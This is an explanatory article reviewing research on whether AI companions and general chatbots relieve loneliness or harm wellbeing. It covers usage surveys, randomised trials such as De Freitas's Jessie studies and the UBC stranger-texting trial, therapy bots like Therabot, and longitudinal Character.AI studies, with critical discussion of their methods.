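# Emotional support from AI companions, tutors and service bots: the risks to users' wellbeing

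## What is an emotional support bot, and who uses one?

An emotional support bot is any conversational AI that people turn to for comfort or company, whether or not it was built for that. Nearly all now run on large language models, programs that learn to continue text by training on vast amounts of it, which lets them converse on almost any subject. Some of these bots play the role of a friend or lover. Others answer questions, teach algebra or process refunds, but some users confide in them too. Research on the effects has grown quickly since 2023, but most of it covers companions and general assistants, and very little covers tutors or service bots.

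### Four products, one model

A companion chatbot acts as a friend, partner or fictional character in a relationship that continues from one conversation to the next. Replika gives each user a single companion, while Character.AI lets users choose among characters or write their own. An AI tutor guides a learner through study tasks. A customer service bot handles questions and complaints for a company. General assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude respond to a wide range of requests, including tax questions and conversations about heartbreak.

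The same model can do all four jobs. Suppose a student types that he has failed a chemistry test and feels stupid. In a companion app whose operator has told the model to play an old friend called Maya, the model might commiserate, mention how nervous he was last week and say that Maya had been thinking about him. A tutoring product would more likely offer a sentence of sympathy and then return to the equations he got wrong. The help window of a firm that sold him a revision course might give him an apology and the refund policy. A general assistant could respond in any of these ways, depending on what he wrote next.

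Product labels are therefore a poor guide to which bots people get emotional support from. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence*, argue that emotional support usually arises by accident, in the middle of a task. A worker who wants help with a tense email starts venting about a colleague, or a patient drafting questions for a doctor mentions that she is frightened. The assistant responds warmly, and the user is now getting emotional support without having decided to seek it. *Playing Games with My Heart* (2026) acknowledges that people use ChatGPT for companionship but examines only apps marketed for that purpose. That scope makes sense for a study of app design, but it would exclude most of the users relevant to a study of wellbeing.

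### What goes into a bot

An emotional support bot is built around a language model, which produces a reply by predicting one fragment of text after another. After its first round of training, the model will continue any kind of document, so developers train it further on human ratings. Usually, people pick the better of two replies, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the developer adjusts the first model until the second scores its replies highly. The raters mostly judge short exchanges. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) argue in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* that developers optimise for approval in brief, isolated conversations but then release the model into relationships that may last for months.

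The operator creates the persona by placing written instructions before the conversation, usually out of the user's sight. These can set a name, a backstory, a tone and forbidden subjects. Memory is also supplied as text. A language model retains nothing between conversations by itself, so the surrounding software saves past chats or short notes about the user and adds whatever seems relevant to the model's input before each reply. When the student writes to Maya, the model receives one long document containing the persona, the notes about his exams, the recent conversation and his new message, and it generates text that continues the document. An operator can therefore change a companion's manner overnight by editing a paragraph or replacing the underlying model.

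Personalisation means adapting replies to one person through memory, a chosen persona or inferred traits. Users do some of this themselves. Elon University's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026) found that 28% of the Americans it classed as companion users had told their bot how to treat them, 19% had named it and 16% had customised its personality. But a British survey, *Large Language Models in the UK* (Enock and Margetts, 2026), found that about three quarters of weekly chatbot users never changed the default tone.

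Some products add a voice, an animated face or a physical body. Those with a visible or physical body, such as on-screen avatars, talking toys and robots, are called embodied conversational agents. For now, products with these features are the exception. In Enock and Margetts's sample, 87% of weekly users mainly exchanged text and 1% mainly used voice.

### From ELIZA to Replika

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, published the first famous chatbot, ELIZA, in 1966. Its best-known script imitated a psychotherapist by spotting keywords and turning the user's statements into questions. Weizenbaum later recalled, with some alarm, that his secretary had watched him write the program and still asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. In the 1990s and 2000s, researchers added animated bodies to such programs. Justine Cassell's group at MIT built Rea, an on-screen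 estate agent who gestured as she talked. Timothy Bickmore and Rosalind Picard had people meet an animated exercise coach called Laura every day for a month, and those whose Laura made small talk and showed empathy were keener to continue working with her. All of these systems relied on scripts, which soon ran out if a user talked a lot. Microsoft's Xiaoice, launched in China in 2014, and Replika, launched in 2017, brought companion bots to a mass market. Large language models then removed the need for scripts. Character.AI and ChatGPT opened to the public in the autumn of 2022, and by 2025 Replika's maker was reporting more than 40 million users, according to *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026).

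### Why people respond socially to a machine

Weizenbaum's secretary knew she was talking to a program. In the 1990s Clifford Nass and colleagues at Stanford showed that reactions like hers are common. In one experiment, people worked with a computer and then rated its performance. Those who entered their ratings on the same computer were kinder than those who used a different one, as if to spare its feelings, and afterwards they denied doing so. Nass's group summed up the finding in the phrase "computers are social actors". On this account, language and turn-taking trigger social habits automatically, even when people don't believe the machine is a person.

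That helps explain why one of Elon University's respondents wrote that AI does not care about its users but is "good at making me feel like it does". It also suggests why reminders that a bot is only software might do less than hoped. Many users go further and at least partly anthropomorphise the bot, which means they see human feelings, intentions or identity in it. About 36% of Elon's companion users agreed that AI cares about their wellbeing. In Britain, 45% of the weekly users studied by Enock and Margetts called their chats slightly human-like, 36% moderately so and 5% completely so.

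Psychologists often describe the resulting bond as parasocial. Donald Horton and Richard Wohl coined the word in 1956 for the one-sided intimacy that television viewers feel with a presenter who doesn't know they exist. It fits chatbots imperfectly, because a chatbot answers, remembers and can ask how a user's job interview went. But the need is still one-sided, since the user may come to miss a bot that does not miss them. That asymmetry is part of the appeal. Shi and colleagues point out that a bot is available at three in the morning, and that confiding in it carries little risk of embarrassment or of burdening anyone.

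### How many people use them

Kirk and colleagues surveyed 2,028 UK adults, a sample matched to the census. A third had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, 8% did so weekly and 4% daily. Only 5% had used AI designed for companionship, while 68% had used general-purpose assistants. These are presumably percentages of that third, since 68% of the full sample would be more people than had used AI for these purposes at all. *Self-Expansion Through AI* (2026) reports a similar split among 467 British and American adults who use AI socially: 75% named a general-purpose model as their companion and 20% named a dedicated app.

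Other surveys have produced figures from 4% to over 70%, largely because they measured different things. Verasight's *Almost no one has bonded emotionally with an AI chatbot* counts people who have felt an emotional or romantic connection. Pew Research Center (2026) asked American adults separately about using chatbots for emotional support and for companionship, and McClain, Anderson and colleagues (2026) put similar questions to teenagers for Pew in *How Teens Use and View AI*. Gallup surveyed young people in 16 countries, as Gault (2026) describes in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*.

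| Survey | People and date | What it counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kirk and colleagues | 2,028 UK adults, published 2025 | Companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year | 33% |
| Enock and Margetts | 2,002 UK adults, December 2025 | Ever used an AI companion, with Replika and Character.AI as examples | 20% |
| Verasight | 1,000 US adults, November 2025 | Ever felt an emotional or romantic connection with a chatbot | 6% |
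| Pew Research Center | 5,119 US adults, February 2026 | Use chatbots for emotional support or advice | 10% |
| Elon University | US adult internet users, May 2026 | Any of seven personal uses in six months, including amusing oneself | 27% |
| McClain and colleagues | 1,458 US teenagers aged 13 to 17, autumn 2025 | Ever got emotional support or advice from a chatbot | 12% |
| Robb and Mann, cited in *Playing Games with My Heart* | 1,060 US teenagers aged 13 to 17, 2025 | Ever used an AI companion | 72% |
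| Gallup, reported by Gault | Over 16,000 people aged 15 to 22, 2026 | Used AI as a companion | 33% |

The figures for American adults are closer together than they look. Elon University's 27% includes people who only wanted amusement. Within that group, 38% said they sometimes chat with AI just to feel less alone. That is about one in ten adult internet users, close to Pew's figure for emotional support. The figure for use described specifically as companionship is lower, at 4% of adults in Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots*.

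The British numbers need more caution. Enock and Margetts recruited through Prolific, an online platform whose members volunteer for studies, and 93% of their respondents had tried a chatbot, compared with 58% nationally in an Ipsos survey for the BBC that they cite. Their 20% figure for AI companions is therefore probably too high for the country as a whole. Some respondents may also have counted ChatGPT as a companion. Nearly a third of those who had used a companion had done so only once or twice. Among weekly chatbot users in the sample, 31% used chatbots at least occasionally for personal and emotional support, which included help with important decisions.

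Estimates vary more among teenagers. Robb and Mann found that 72% had ever tried an AI companion, and that 33% had used one for social purposes such as friendship, emotional support, role-play or romance. McClain and colleagues' figures are well below that, with 12% having sought emotional support from a chatbot and 16% having used one for casual conversation. The lower figures are a better guide to how many American teenagers use a bot for comfort, since the 72% covers use for any reason.

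Youth is the most consistent predictor of use. One in five American adults under 30 gets emotional support from chatbots, according to Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support*. In Enock and Margetts's data, the odds of such use fell by about a quarter with each extra decade of age. Men in the same data were less likely than women to seek support from a chatbot and more likely to use one for role-play.

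Company statistics look much smaller because they count conversations instead of people. Shi and colleagues put emotional support at about 3% of interactions on ChatGPT and Claude. Someone who asks for forty recipes and confides once adds little to that percentage, but the survey still counts them as a full user. None of these sources shows how many people have sought comfort from a tutor or a customer service bot. The nearest figure is that 54% of American teenagers have used chatbots for help with schoolwork, but this doesn't show what they confide.

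### How researchers measure the effects

Loneliness has the best-established measure, the UCLA Loneliness Scale, which has 20 questions about how often a person feels, for example, that nobody really knows them. A three-item version covers how often people lack companionship, feel left out and feel isolated. It is short enough for a survey or interview, and *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025) used it with 18 users of companion apps. For general wellbeing, many studies use short questionnaires such as the World Health Organization's five-item index, which covers mood, energy and interest in life over the past two weeks. A mood rating taken straight after a chat measures something more fleeting, and a bot could easily improve it without changing the other scores.

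Emotional dependence means relying on a bot for emotional needs to the point of being distressed without it or losing other support. Psychiatry has no agreed diagnosis for it, so researchers use indirect measures. Kirk and colleagues asked participants each week how sad they felt when conversations ended, which they call separation distress. They also measured whether people wanted to take problems to the AI between sessions and how comfortable they were disclosing personal information. Elon University asked companion users how they would feel if they could no longer talk to AI about personal matters. Of those users, 24% said they would miss it a lot and 36% said they would not miss it at all. People can miss something a lot and still have a healthy attachment to it, so answers like these can suggest dependence but cannot establish it.

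What a study can show depends on its design and whom it recruits. Gallup found that young people who used AI as a companion were lonelier than those who did not. Its researchers warned that the data "cannot determine whether young people turn to AI because they feel lonely" or whether the AI affects their social lives. If lonely people seek out bots, this selection effect would produce the correlation even if the bots did nothing. Surveying the same people repeatedly helps to show which came first, though another event, such as a divorce, could still cause both. *Digital Companionship* (2025) admitted only people who spent more than three hours a week with ChatGPT or Replika, so its results describe committed users.

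A randomised controlled trial deals with selection by assigning people to conditions by chance. Kirk and colleagues, for example, randomly gave participants warmer or colder versions of one model, so a lasting difference between the groups can be attributed to the warmth. But the conditions are artificial. Their participants talked to an assigned bot for five to ten minutes every weekday over four weeks, whereas someone outside a trial may have chosen a companion two years ago and talk to it every night. A trial that compares one chatbot with another also cannot show whether either is better than phoning a friend.

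Case reports, court filings and leaked chat logs provide evidence on harms that researchers cannot ethically study in trials, including psychosis and suicide. A full transcript can show what a bot wrote and how a user's replies changed over months, in far more detail than any questionnaire. However, a single case has no comparison group, and it comes to light because something went badly wrong. It can establish that a kind of harm happens alongside heavy use of a bot, but not how often it happens or what would have happened to the same person without the bot.

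## Do these bots relieve loneliness in the short term?

People tend to feel a little less lonely just after talking to a friendly bot, and randomised experiments suggest that the chat causes this. There is much less evidence that the effect is still there a day or two later. In an experiment that compared two weeks of daily chats with a bot to two weeks of texting a stranger, only texting the stranger reduced loneliness.

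### Fifteen minutes with Jessie

Most of the evidence for a benefit comes from one set of studies, *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024). The researchers first examined App Store reviews, where loneliness came up in 19.5% of Replika's but only 0.4% of ChatGPT's. Replika reviewers who mentioned loneliness gave the app 4.7 stars on average, compared with 4.0 from the rest. But reviewers are self-selected, and lonely people may give higher ratings in general, so the team then ran experiments.

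In the first, adults from an online work platform spent 15 minutes on one of five activities. One group chatted with Jessie, a GPT-3 bot instructed to be interesting and very talkative. A second group also chatted with Jessie, but the researchers told them it was human. The other three groups chatted with another participant, watched YouTube or did nothing. Everyone completed the three-item UCLA scale before and after, scored here out of 100, where higher means lonelier.

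| Activity | People analysed | Loneliness before | Loneliness after | Effect size (d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatting with a bot | 54 | 33.5 | 26.8 | 0.25 |
| Chatting with a bot they believed was human | 32 | 42.7 | 32.8 | 0.30 |
| Chatting with a person | 46 | 38.4 | 31.3 | 0.24 |
| Watching YouTube | 37 | 31.9 | 28.8 | 0.11 (not significant) |
| Doing nothing | 58 | 41.2 | 46.1 | −0.15 (lonelier) |

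The effect size, Cohen's d, is the change divided by the spread of people's scores. Researchers usually call 0.2 small and 0.5 medium, so the relief was modest. It was also larger than people had predicted beforehand.

De Freitas and his co-authors concluded that the bot relieved loneliness about as well as a person did. Loneliness fell by almost the same amount in both groups, but with only 54 and 46 people in them, the study could have missed a moderate difference. The person was also a stranger, paid to chat for 15 minutes. The researchers excluded about half of the 601 people they recruited, mostly because of one confusing question about what the survey had asked them. The main results held when the researchers included those people.

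The next experiment lasted a week. Every day, 314 people talked for 15 minutes to an improved Jessie, which now ran on GPT-4 and could draw on notes from earlier conversations. A control group of 362 people didn't chat and only reported their loneliness once a day. Among those who chatted, loneliness fell from an average of 36.6 before a session to 30.7 after it (d = 0.20). The drop was largest on the first day and roughly constant after that. Their scores after chatting were lower than the control group's on all seven days, though the gap was statistically clear on only four. More people dropped out of the chatting group (23% against 14%), but the results were similar when the researchers matched the two groups on demographics or included the dropouts.

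Loneliness also drifted down over the week in both the bot and control groups, so the bot probably didn't cause this weekly decline. De Freitas (2026), in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, therefore calls the relief acute rather than durable, because people felt it at each session but it did not build up from one session to the next.

### Why a friendly bot helps

To find out what reduced loneliness, De Freitas and colleagues gave each of 1,381 people one of three bots, all built on GPT-4. The first was a caring companion. The second was an assistant that would discuss anything but had instructions to be formal and avoid personal interaction. The third could only help with grammar, arithmetic and unit conversion. Loneliness fell by 8.7 points with the companion and 2.1 with the assistant, and did not fall with the third.

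People also rated how heard they felt, for example whether the bot had put itself in their shoes. The companion averaged 71 out of 100, the assistant 25 and the limited bot 12. In the team's statistical model, feeling heard explained more than twice as much of the companion's advantage as people's ratings of its conversational skill. Because all the bots used the same underlying model, these results are good evidence that a bot's manner matters. They are weaker evidence that feeling heard is exactly how the companion relieved loneliness, because people rated their loneliness and the bot in the same sitting, and someone whose mood has just improved may rate the bot more generously.

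The published version, *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026), tests two simpler explanations, that people benefit from expressing their feelings or from being busy with something else, and finds that neither is enough by itself. De Freitas and his co-authors also worried that asking people about loneliness before the chat might prime them to report an improvement, so they ran a further experiment with 713 people and asked only afterwards. Loneliness averaged 25.6 among those who had talked to the companion and 36.9 among those who had used the limited bot, a difference of d = 0.40.

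The weak result for the assistant shouldn't reassure or worry anyone about ChatGPT, because the researchers deliberately made their assistant cold. The general-purpose assistants that most people now use for comfort often respond with sympathy, so in this respect they may be closer to Jessie.

### Two weeks with a bot, a stranger or a journal

Ruo-Ning Li, Elizabeth Dunn and colleagues at the University of British Columbia (UBC) asked whether any of this lasts. UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* describes their trial of 296 students in their first semester. For two weeks, one group sent daily messages to Sam, a bot that the researchers had designed to listen, validate feelings and check in like a caring friend. Students in the second group each texted another first-year student, chosen at random. The third group wrote one sentence a day in a journal.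 All the students completed the UCLA scale before the trial and again on day 15.

Over the fortnight, only the students who texted another student became less lonely. According to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*, their loneliness fell by around 9%, compared with around 2% in both the bot and journal groups. Yet the bot, Sam, expressed more empathy than the human partners did, and students reported less negative mood after talking to it than after writing in the journal.

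Li's explanation is that people also need to give support. Students were more likely to respond in kind to a person's sympathy than to the bot's, and Li suggests that being useful to someone makes people feel they matter. The trial did not test this separately. A simpler possible explanation is that a student who texts a classmate for two weeks may end up with a new friend, or at least a familiar face on campus, which should lower their score on a loneliness questionnaire.

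De Freitas objects to the comparison because the human pairs met briefly face to face before they started texting, and because it is unclear whether the bot remembered anything between sessions. Both could have put the bot at a disadvantage. The possible lack of memory is the more serious problem, since a bot that forgets earlier conversations is a poor example of a companion app. The face-to-face meeting matters less for anyone deciding between a bot and a person, because being able to meet is one of the things a person offers.

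### How both results can hold

The two teams mostly measured different things. Suppose a student scores 37 for loneliness every evening before a chat, 31 after it and 37 again by the next day. De Freitas's method would record a benefit on each day of the week, while Li's, with one measurement before the fortnight and one after, would record no change. Li accepts the short-term effect and told 404 Media that people asked straight after the interaction do feel better.

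The participants also differed. De Freitas's took part alone at a computer, and their average age in the main experiments was about 40. Li's were new students surrounded by others who were also looking for friends, which is close to ideal for a scheme that pairs people up. The amount of contact may have mattered too. De Freitas's participants talked for 15 minutes a day, while Li's needed only one interaction a day and typically sent eight to ten messages.

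Most of De Freitas's results show that a companion relieves loneliness better than doing nothing or using a bot that won't discuss feelings. That is useful to know if the user would otherwise have been alone. But his only comparison with a person lasted 15 minutes, too short for strangers to get to know each other. In Li's trial, where users had two weeks with a human partner, the bot did worse than the person. So a bot can be better than nothing in the short term and still help less than a person would over a few weeks. Advertisers who say only that companions "reduce loneliness" leave out what they are comparing them with.

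Other trials that measured loneliness over weeks have had mixed results. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) assigned 183 adults to ten minutes a day of either Replika or word games such as Wordle. After 21 days, the groups did not differ significantly in loneliness or in social health, a measure of how people feel about their relationships and community. Users who saw Replika as more human reported that it had helped their relationships, but their social health scores were no different. Because 155 people finished, the trial could easily have failed to detect an effect as small as De Freitas's, though it would probably have detected a large one.

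A more encouraging result comes from Flourish, a wellbeing app that uses generative AI. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (Cachia, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared it with a waiting list over six weeks among 486 American undergraduates. De Freitas, a co-author, reports that students with the app became less lonely than those without it and felt more connected to their university. However, the lead author works for the company that makes the app, and the students on the waiting list got nothing in the meantime, so the study again shows only that a bot did better than no help. *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports the opposite result from a French experiment with 12,365 adults, in which loneliness had risen after 28 days of personal conversations with chatbots.

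### Bots built for therapy

Some of the most impressive results come from bots that therapists helped to design. The best known is Therabot, which researchers at Dartmouth College have been developing since 2019. They trained it on dialogues based on cognitive behavioural therapy, a structured treatment for unhelpful thoughts and habits. *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment* (Heinz, Mackin, Trudeau and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of 210 adults with depression, generalised anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. The researchers gave 106 of them Therabot for eight weeks, with daily prompts to use it for the first four, and put the others on a waiting list.

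Symptoms improved more in the Therabot group than in the waiting group at both four and eight weeks. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) gives average falls among users of 51% for depression, 31% for anxiety and 19% for concerns about weight and body image. These percentages compare users with their own starting point, so they include any improvement that would have happened anyway. The comparison with the waiting group is the better guide, but it cannot separate the effect of the therapy from the effect of getting some attention. The researchers call for a trial against an active alternative.

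None of this shows that Replika or Character.AI would have the same effect. The main outcomes were psychiatric symptoms, and a person can become less depressed while remaining just as lonely. Staff also monitored Therabot during the trial. They stepped in 15 times over safety concerns such as suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct inappropriate responses such as medical advice. People using companion bots have no research team reading their conversations. *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (Psychiatric News, 2025) quotes Heinz as saying that companion bots "are not trained or evaluated for treating clinical-level mental health symptoms".

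A therapy bot is not necessarily better than an ordinary one, though. *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, Novak and colleagues, 2026) compared the two in 147 adults who were not in psychiatric treatment. For three weeks, one group used an app built around solution-focused therapy, which steers people towards small practical steps. A second group talked to ordinary ChatGPT about whatever was bothering them, and a third did neither. Compared with the third group, depression scores on one standard questionnaire fell by nearly the same amount with the therapy app (d = 0.47) and with ChatGPT (d = 0.44). Neither bot made a significant difference on a second depression scale, or to anxiety or general wellbeing. This pilot was too small to show that the two bots are equally good, but it gives no evidence that the therapy app works better.

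The wider evidence on therapy bots is mixed. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* pools ten trials of depression and finds a modest benefit (d = 0.40), but finds practically none in eight trials of anxiety. By contrast, ReachMD's *Conversational AI Agent Eases Psychiatric Symptoms In Randomized Trial* (2026) describes a trial in which distressed university students had lower anxiety after 12 weeks with a conversational AI platform than after face-to-face group therapy. This doesn't contradict Li's finding about loneliness, because the trial measured anxiety and the human alternative was group therapy.

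In *Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health*, Hull, Zhang and colleagues (2025) followed 299 adults using a bot designed for mental health and found that their loneliness decreased. The study had no control group, so the bot may not have caused the improvement. People often sign up for help when they feel at their worst, and many would feel better a few weeks later even without the bot.

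### Do people with nobody else gain most?

The strongest argument for these bots is that many of their users have no better option. Nicholas Jacobson, Therabot's senior researcher, told Dartmouth that there are "nowhere near enough providers to go around". He estimates that the United States has 1,600 patients with depression or anxiety for every available provider. De Freitas argues similarly about companionship in *Can AI make us less lonely?*, urging an open mind towards "any tool that helps at all". On this view, comparing a bot with a good friend or therapist is unfair because the people who need the bot most have neither.

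Sasin's *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2025), an account of a seminar by De Freitas, reports that the loneliest participants in his experiments gained the most from the bot. That is plausible, but high loneliness scores have more room to fall, and people who score unusually high once tend to score lower the next time. The evidence would be convincing if the bot's advantage over a control group grew with loneliness. Even then, the loneliest people aren't necessarily those who have nobody, since some people feel lonely in a busy household.

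Almost three quarters of the people who used Therabot in its trial were receiving no medication or other therapy at the time. So a supervised bot can reach untreated people and probably help them, although the trial does not show that they benefited more than people who already had care.

Evidence from companion apps is more dramatic but less secure. De Freitas describes a survey of 1,006 students who used Replika, of whom 90% were lonely, compared with 53% in similar student populations. Thirty of them, or 3%, wrote without prompting that the app had stopped them from thinking about suicide. These reports deserve to be taken seriously, but they come from people who were still using the app and thought well enough of it to say so.

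Researchers also often mention older people. Dunn told UBC Psychology that companions might be valuable for isolated people such as elderly adults, who have fewer chances to socialise than students do. Osmonbekov reports that loneliness declined among nearly 1,000 older adults who used a chatbot in a New York pilot, but a decline alone doesn't show that the chatbot caused it.

The argument from access also assumes that users would otherwise have no support. Li's trial casts doubt on this. Its human partners were untrained strangers with a messaging app, yet the group paired with them was the most likely of the three to keep up the habit after the study ended. A university could copy that scheme for very little money. It would be harder to arrange for a housebound widower who can't sleep, and for him a bot that helps for an hour may still be worth having.

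## Does regular use over months go with lower wellbeing?

People who use a bot heavily, or mainly for companionship, tend to report slightly lower wellbeing than other users. But the studies that followed people for up to a year don't show that the bot causes this.

One explanation is the selection effect, in which lonely or unhappy people seek out bots. The other is displacement, in which time with a bot replaces time with people and so lowers wellbeing. Suppose a woman moves to a city where she knows nobody and starts talking to a companion every evening. A survey six months later would record a lonely person who uses a bot a lot. The move may have caused both the loneliness and the chatting, or she may have stayed lonely because she talked to the bot instead of joining a choir, or both.

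### Four weeks with ChatGPT

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI in which 981 American adults used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned them to use text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to talk about personal subjects such as a treasured memory, practical ones such as budgeting, or anything they liked. There were nine groups of about 109 people. Questionnaires measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the bot and problematic use.

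The current version of *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) reports no significant effect of either the mode or the type of conversation. People who chose to use the bot more did consistently worse, whichever group they were in.

The researchers first gave a different account, in March 2025. OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) reported that voice went with better wellbeing when people used it briefly and worse outcomes when they used it for long periods each day. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) added that, for the same amount of use, people with either voice were less lonely and less dependent than people who typed. Anyone who cites the trial as evidence that voice is better for users is relying on this older account.

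The older result depended on comparing people who had used the bot for the same length of time. Participants chose how long to talk after the researchers had assigned them to a group, so adjusting for usage time can undo the benefit of random assignment. For example, if an engaging voice led lonely people to talk for longer, voice users and text users with equal minutes would no longer be similar.

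The current result does not prove that the modes are equally safe. With about 327 people in each, the trial would probably have detected a difference of a quarter of a standard deviation (the usual measure of how much people's scores vary), but it could easily have missed a smaller one. On average, participants were less lonely at the end and also socialised less, but the trial had no group that went without ChatGPT, so either change might have happened without it.

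Phang and colleagues found that the heaviest users of ChatGPT ended the month with less social contact, more emotional dependence and more problematic use. This is a correlation, because the researchers did not decide who would use the bot more. Most participants did little beyond the required five minutes. A small group went well past it, but even the heaviest user averaged less than half an hour a day. So little time with ChatGPT seems unlikely to have ended many friendships. It seems more likely that people having a bad month turned to it more often.

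The analysis adjusted for people's starting scores, which removes some of the selection effect, but this cannot account for something that went wrong for a participant in the second week. The starting scores for dependence and problematic use also came from the end of the first week, when the bot might already have had some influence. Only 39% of the 2,539 people recruited completed the study, and those who found the daily chats dull or upsetting may have been among the first to leave.

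### Emotional use is concentrated in a few people

Alongside the trial, OpenAI analysed more than 3 million real ChatGPT conversations. Phang and colleagues used a language model to label them for emotional cues, such as a user asking for support or the bot calling someone "honey", so that no employee had to read them. They compared a random sample of voice mode users with the heaviest users, who had ranked among the top 1,000 by number of voice messages on at least one day of the study.

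Most conversations contained no emotional signs. Even among about 6,000 heavy users, most people showed any given sign in fewer than 1% of their conversations, if at all, but a few showed some signs in more than half. Over three months, most heavy users' conversations did not become more emotional, but a small minority's did. OpenAI also surveyed users and received 4,076 replies. Heavy users were slightly more likely than others to call ChatGPT a friend, though only a minority of either group did.

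This pattern means that an average across all users could look healthy while a small group was doing badly. The analysis can't show whether that group was harmed, because OpenAI did not track these users' wellbeing and knew little about the rest of their lives.

In an earlier sample of nearly 400,000 ordinary conversations, most emotional signs were three to ten times as common in voice chats as in text. In the trial, which randomly assigned people to voice or text, the bot's own messages showed such signs more often in text. The gap in ordinary use was therefore probably a selection effect, which had more to do with who chose to speak to ChatGPT, and about what, than with the voice itself.

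### Companionship on Character.AI

People mostly use ChatGPT as a tool, so a sample of its users contains few committed companionship users. In *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (2025; published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2026), Zhang, Zhao and colleagues surveyed 1,131 American adults who used Character.AI, a platform where companionship is common. Of these, 237 also shared their chat histories, which contained 464,687 messages. They measured wellbeing with six questions on a seven-point scale, covering life satisfaction, good and bad feelings, loneliness, support and belonging.

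The researchers identified companionship use in three ways. Only 12% of users gave companionship as their main reason for using the site, but 51% used words such as "friend" or "partner" when asked to describe their relationship with the bots. Among those who shared their chats, 93% had at least one conversation that the researchers' software classed as companionship.

On all three measures, companionship use went with lower wellbeing. People who gave it as their main reason for using a chatbot scored about half a point lower than other equally intensive users, and those who described a bot as a companion scored about a third of a point lower. Intensive use in general went with higher wellbeing in the survey data, though not in the chat histories. That may be partly because the team's intensity scale covers both time spent and whether people are proud to tell others about their chatbots,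 so someone who is ashamed of the habit gets a lower intensity score.

Users with fewer close friends and relatives were more likely to want companionship from the bots and confided in them more, but did not use the bots more intensively overall. But single people were slightly less likely than people in relationships to use the bots mainly for companionship. If the bots made up for missing friends, having few friends should matter less to the wellbeing of people who used them for companionship. Zhang and colleagues found no sign of this, and a further test suggested that any such benefit was too small to matter.

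The gap in wellbeing was larger among companionship users who confided more. This may reflect existing unhappiness rather than harm from confiding in a bot. Of the conversations in which users revealed most about themselves, 61% involved emotional distress and 18% involved suicidal thoughts. One user recalled foster parents calling them "bad" and asked whether the bot could be a "pretend parent". People with experiences like these were probably unhappy long before they opened the app. The pattern appeared only when the researchers defined companionship by users' main reason for using the bot, not by their descriptions of the relationship.

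The regressions contain another hint of selection. The gap for people who mainly wanted companionship is 0.48 points in one model, but 0.22 in a model that accounts for how many close ties people have. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the second model leaves out how intensively people used the bots. Still, part of the larger gap may exist because companionship users have fewer friends.

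The researchers note that unhappy people may seek out companionship and use it more intensely. Stanford HAI was less careful in publicizing the study. Its headline, *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026), is about change over time, but the researchers surveyed each person only once and so could not detect any change.

### The same users a year later

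Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) come closer to testing that in *Living with AI Companions*. They surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and surveyed 439 of them again after an average of 12 months. By then 108 had stopped using chatbots. Among the other 331, the number who described their bots in terms of companionship had risen from 173 to 217. People who had used the bots intensively at the start were more likely to use them for companionship a year later, whatever their original reason. This fits the view of Shi and colleagues that people often come to rely on a bot emotionally without planning to.

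Heavy use at the start did not directly predict lower wellbeing a year later, once the researchers accounted for starting wellbeing and later use (the coefficient was −0.03, statistically indistinguishable from zero). However, heavy users at the start tended to be heavy users a year later, and heavy users at that point had lower wellbeing. This is compatible with harm from sustained use, but the association between later use and lower wellbeing relies on answers people gave in the same survey, so it has much the same weakness as the earlier study.

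The raw average for life satisfaction fell from 4.99 out of 7 in the first survey to 4.41 in the second. At least some of that fall must come from a change in who answered, because the first average includes everyone who took part at the start, and happier people were less likely to return.

### How large is the displacement effect?

The follow-up also tested whether the link with wellbeing ran through time spent with other people. Zhang and colleagues asked participants in the second survey how long they spent each day talking to people face to face. Someone whose bot use was one standard deviation above average reported 0.17 standard deviations less time with people. Each extra standard deviation of time with people went with about 0.14 standard deviations more wellbeing. Multiplying the two gives the indirect effect, which is the part of the link that runs through time with people:

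−0.17 × 0.14 ≈ −0.024

The researchers obtained similar results for each of their measures of bot use.

| Measure of bot use | Link with time in person | Indirect link with wellbeing | Remaining link with wellbeing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intensity of use | −0.17 | −0.02 | −0.06 (not significant) |
| Companionship, from users' descriptions | −0.14 | −0.02 | −0.05 (not significant) |
| Self-disclosure | −0.15 | −0.02 | −0.05 (not significant) |

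An effect of −0.024 standard deviations is very small. It would move a person in the middle of a group of 100 down about one place. On the seven-point wellbeing scale it is roughly 0.03 of a point, and even someone whose use was two standard deviations above average would score only about 0.06 lower. No individual would notice a difference that small, though it might matter across millions of users if the effect were causal.

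Zhang and colleagues conclude that lower in-person interaction "mainly explained" the link between bot use and wellbeing, but the table doesn't support this very well. The link that remains after accounting for in-person interaction is more than twice as large as the indirect link through it, so in-person interaction accounts for less than a third of the total. The remaining link was not statistically significant, but with 439 people that is weak evidence that it is zero.

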